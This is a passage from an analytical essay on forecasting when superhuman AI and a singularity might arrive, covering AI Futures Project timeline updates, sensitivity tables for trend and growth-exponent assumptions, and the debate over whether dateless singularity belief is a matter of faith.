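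In August the group tried two new methods, extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolating the revenue of AI companies. Both gave dates close to those from task length, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three methods himself, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) still gave very wide ranges. Lifland put a 10 percent chance on an Automated Coder arriving by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance on it arriving after October 2070.

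METR's report came out less than three months later, and Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent even in the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs.

A miss like this could mean that the model was wrong, that something unlikely had happened, or that the 1.7 was too high. Suppose someone fully trusted the model's 4 percent and thought an assessment like METR's would report such a large speed-up 80 percent of the time if it was real and 15 percent of the time if it wasn't. After reading the report, they should give the speed-up only an 18 percent chance of being real. Nobody trusted the model that much, not even its builders, so they were right to change their forecasts. But they changed them a lot because of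 one uncertain estimate from one company.

Their November dates also depend on how they used that estimate. They extended recent trends in various ways and got dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. In a second method, they kept only the runs of their old model that matched the 1.7, which gave a median of February 2027. Fewer than one run in 25 would have matched with Kokotajlo's inputs. Using these runs means trusting most of the assumptions of a model that had just failed. The simpler extrapolations seem a better guide, though they assume that a recent and poorly measured trend will last.

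In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He warned against plans whose success depends on whether the crucial events happen in 2027.

### Different milestones

Some of the disagreement about dates arises because forecasters are predicting different events. The AI Futures Project has itself used at least four milestones. Its first, the superhuman coder, was more demanding than the Automated Coder that replaced it. For a superhuman coder, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) required that a company be able to use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it had human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the best of them. An AI could therefore replace every programmer at a company without meeting this standard.

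Mowshowitz lists other dates people may mean, such as when AI has large effects on the physical world, when people can no longer change the outcome, and when AI is visibly in charge. Kokotajlo, for example, has forecast two different events. In November 2020 he gave a 50 percent chance that a "point of no return" would come by 2030, and in April 2025 his median for AGI was 2028. A reader can't tell from these two forecasts whether his timeline had shortened, because people might lose the ability to change course before or after AGI arrives.

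### Uncertain trends

Forecasters who agree on a milestone and on the data can still get very different dates. In March 2025, according to METR's measurements, the best public AI system could complete, with 80 percent reliability, programming tasks that took a person 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the length of task AI could handle was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic's central guess was that a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks that take a person a month and a half, while Lifland's was tasks that take ten years. They also did not know whether the doublings would speed up or slow down, so they considered versions in which each took 10 percent less or 10 percent more time than the last.

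The table shows how long each combination would take from March 2025, assuming 2,000 working hours per year. It leaves out the adjustments that Lifland and Jurkovic made for cost, speed and AI's help with research.

| Time for each doubling | To tasks of 1.5 months | To tasks of 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent shorter than the last | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |
| Always 4.5 months | 3.7 years | 6.1 years |
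| 10 percent longer than the last | 5.9 years | 14 years |

The six dates run from the summer of 2027 to 2039, and all start from the same measurement. Lifland put a 45 percent chance on the top row, 45 percent on the middle row and 10 percent on the bottom row. He was even less certain about the task length required, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. But a longer requirement delays the date less than one might expect, because at a steady 4.5 months per doubling, task length would reach even 1,200 years in less than nine years.

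The uncertainty remains even in a simpler model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with eight adjustable quantities, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Its median date for AI to do more than 99 percent of AI research was late 2032. But in most of its runs, AI became between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035.

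### Deliberate slowdowns

People can also choose to slow AI development. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that neither governments nor AI companies would do so, and that no pandemic, nuclear war or major supply problem would intervene. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group admitted that it had not properly explained whether its later forecasts were of what would actually happen or of what would happen without a slowdown. It now forecasts when AI will reach each milestone if companies go as fast as they technically can.

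A conditional forecast is easier to make, but readers often miss the condition. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 25 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that date. The overall chance that it will arrive by then is 45 percent. A forecaster might also help bring about a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues used their November forecast to call for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, and if they persuade enough people, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

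### A small change in the exponent

The equation for self-improving AI, dA/dt = kA^p, shows why better data might not settle the date soon. If capability A starts at 1 and the growth exponent p is above 1, A reaches infinity in 1/(k(p − 1)) years. The table uses k = 0.5 per year, so A initially grows at 50 percent a year in every row.

| p | A after one year | Time to grow a thousandfold | Time to infinity |
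| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 20 years | Never |
| 1 | 1.65 | 14 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 1.69 | 7.5 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 3.9 years | 4 years |

After a year, the values of A for p = 0.9 and p = 1.2 differ by 4 percent, which is probably less than the error in any measure of AI capability. Yet A reaches infinity in ten years if p = 1.2 and never does if p = 0.9. In Jones's equation, if ideas get harder to find at a rate of β = 0.5, exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 correspond to returns to research, r, of 0.8 and 1.2. Both values of r are well within the range consistent with the evidence on software.

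The time needed for a thousandfold gain is much less sensitive, but it still varies by a factor of five across the table, even though the table assumes that the starting rate is known exactly and that progress has no ceiling.

### Likely, but in no particular year

A singularity can be likely even if its date is uncertain. Suppose someone gives a singularity a 4 percent chance of happening in any year if it hasn't happened already. The chance of getting through fifty years without one is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13 percent. The chance of a singularity within fifty years is therefore about 87 percent, even though no single year has more than a 4 percent chance.

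The example assumes that a singularity is possible and that nothing will permanently prevent it. A more cautious person might start with a 30 percent chance that it never happens, perhaps because of a low ceiling on intelligence or a permanent ban. If they apply the 4 percent yearly chance only to the remaining 70 percent, the chance of a singularity within fifty years is about 61 percent. As in Marta's case, each year without a singularity makes it more likely that one will never happen.

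| Years without a singularity | Chance that it never happens | Chance within the next fifty years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 percent | 61 percent |
| 10 | 39 percent | 53 percent |
| 20 | 49 percent | 44 percent |
| 50 | 77 percent | 20 percent |
| 100 | 96 percent | 3 percent |

This person names no date, but their figures imply a median arrival time, because the chance that a singularity has happened passes 50 percent in the 31st year. Someone vaguer might say only that the yearly chance is between 1 and 10 percent. They would then have a range of medians, and they could still say that a singularity is more likely within a century than within a decade.

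The arithmetic shows only that the belief is consistent. The 4 percent is invented, and anyone who holds the belief would have to defend their own figure with evidence about AI research and how far intelligence can improve.

### The charge of faith

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello don't think believers can defend such a figure. In "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", a chapter in the 2012 collection, they compare the singularity to the miracles of Christianity. Both are momentous events, far from the present, that nobody alive has seen. They argue that a rational person should believe in such an event only on the basis of direct observation or a valid argument whose premises are all at least probable. Someone who believes without either is relying on faith, which makes them a fideist. They don't conclude that the singularity won't happen, since a belief held on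 faith can be true.

They test Chalmers's argument that people will create AI, which will create AI+, which will create superintelligence. They accept that the argument is valid but reject its premises. They argue that human-level AI isn't certain to arrive, because it is at least mathematically consistent that the human mind processes information in ways no ordinary computer can. They don't find it probable either. More than two thousand years after Aristotle's work on logic, they write, no machine could write the simple programs that teachers assign to beginners, and a sharp toddler was far better at conversation than any computer. They also complain that believers never explain what a superintelligence could do that people can't, apart from working faster.

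In one of the two replies published with the chapter, Michael Anissimov defends the singularity, objecting that there is little reason to think the mind goes beyond an ordinary computer. Most cognitive scientists, he says, regard intelligence as a collection of procedures that a computer could carry out. This makes the first premise more probable, though it doesn't make human-level AI certain, and the three critics' weakest standard requires only probability.

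Vinge concedes that pure reasoning is of little use here, as it is almost everywhere outside mathematics. He adds that people who plan for new technology can rarely do decisive experiments either, so they have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming true. He doesn't mind if some of them have a little faith, because entrepreneurs without any would fail less but also innovate less. He also gives an example of the difference that the critics couldn't find. If a machine could pass a demanding version of Turing's test by conversing as well as a person, the same machine running much faster would count as weakly superhuman.

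Vinge thought computers of 2012 might already be able to meet the programming challenge. AI systems now write far harder programs than beginners do, and they hold conversations that no toddler could. The critics' best evidence against the first premise therefore now supports it. The premises about AI+ and superintelligence have gained less support, because they concern what machines will do after they match people.

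The charge that belief in a singularity is a matter of faith also fits dated beliefs better than dateless ones. The chapter defines the singularity as something that will happen within a century, and it sets aside Chalmers's "within centuries" as too long to be the foreseeable future. Selmer Bringsjord had himself predicted in a 1992 book that a machine would pass Turing's test, and the chapter notes that he gave no timeline. If that belief was reasonable, the lack of a date can't be what makes belief in a singularity a matter of faith.

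A fideist keeps believing whatever the evidence. The cautious person in the example starts at 61 percent and drops to 20 percent after fifty years without the event. They might have chosen poor figures, but they have said in advance how many uneventful years it would take to change their mind.

### When a dateless claim becomes untestable

Some people could wait forever without changing their estimate. Suppose someone is certain that the yearly chance of a singularity is 4 percent and leaves no room for "never". After fifty uneventful years, they would still put the chance for the next fifty at 87 percent, and they would do so again fifty years later. Other people would notice that this view gave a century without a singularity only about a 2 percent chance, but the person who held it would not revise it. A dateless claim also becomes untestable if its defenders lower the milestone whenever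 progress disappoints them, or if they accept nothing before the end of time as a sign of failure.

Predictions about the nearer future can prevent this. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with what actually happened. They had expected AI to score 85 percent on a test of fixing software by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. They had predicted $18 billion in annual revenue for OpenAI, and it reached about $20 billion. Overall, measured progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. By November, however, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both results can be right, because the first concerns how fast AI and the companies behind it have developed, and the second how much AI helps the people who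 build it.

Kokotajlo's August forecast gives a more direct test, which doesn't require waiting for the Automated Coder. He estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, a 100% gain over their unaided speed, and that this gain was doubling every five months. If so, AI should make them about three times as fast by January 2027, five times by June and nine times by November. If they are still only two or three times as fast at the end of 2027, the trend has not held.

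A benchmark result can test one person's belief about when human-level AI will arrive without testing another's. Epoch AI found in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But someone might expect it later because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress toward it, and a high score would not change their view. To make their belief testable, they would need to name some other sign, such as AI choosing good research directions without help.

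Even a forecast with a date needs this kind of care. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make Anthropic's forecast precise enough to be proved wrong, and predicts that it will clearly have failed by the middle of 2027. But it is unclear whether Anthropic meant that the chance was above 50 percent. If it meant 30 percent, a miss would not be very surprising. The public might also learn the outcome late, because a company can keep its most powerful AI to itself.

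Forecasters can also tie a deadline to an event instead of a calendar year. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder in less than a year, and a 60 percent chance in less than three. Neither figure depends on when the Automated Coder arrives. Someone who thinks a singularity is likely but names no year could say that superintelligence will probably arrive within ten years of AI taking over all AI research, provided companies keep improving it without a deliberate slowdown. If ten such years pass and AI is still at roughly the human level, they should conclude that the returns to research are too low, or the limit on AI capability too close to the human level, for the singularity they expected.
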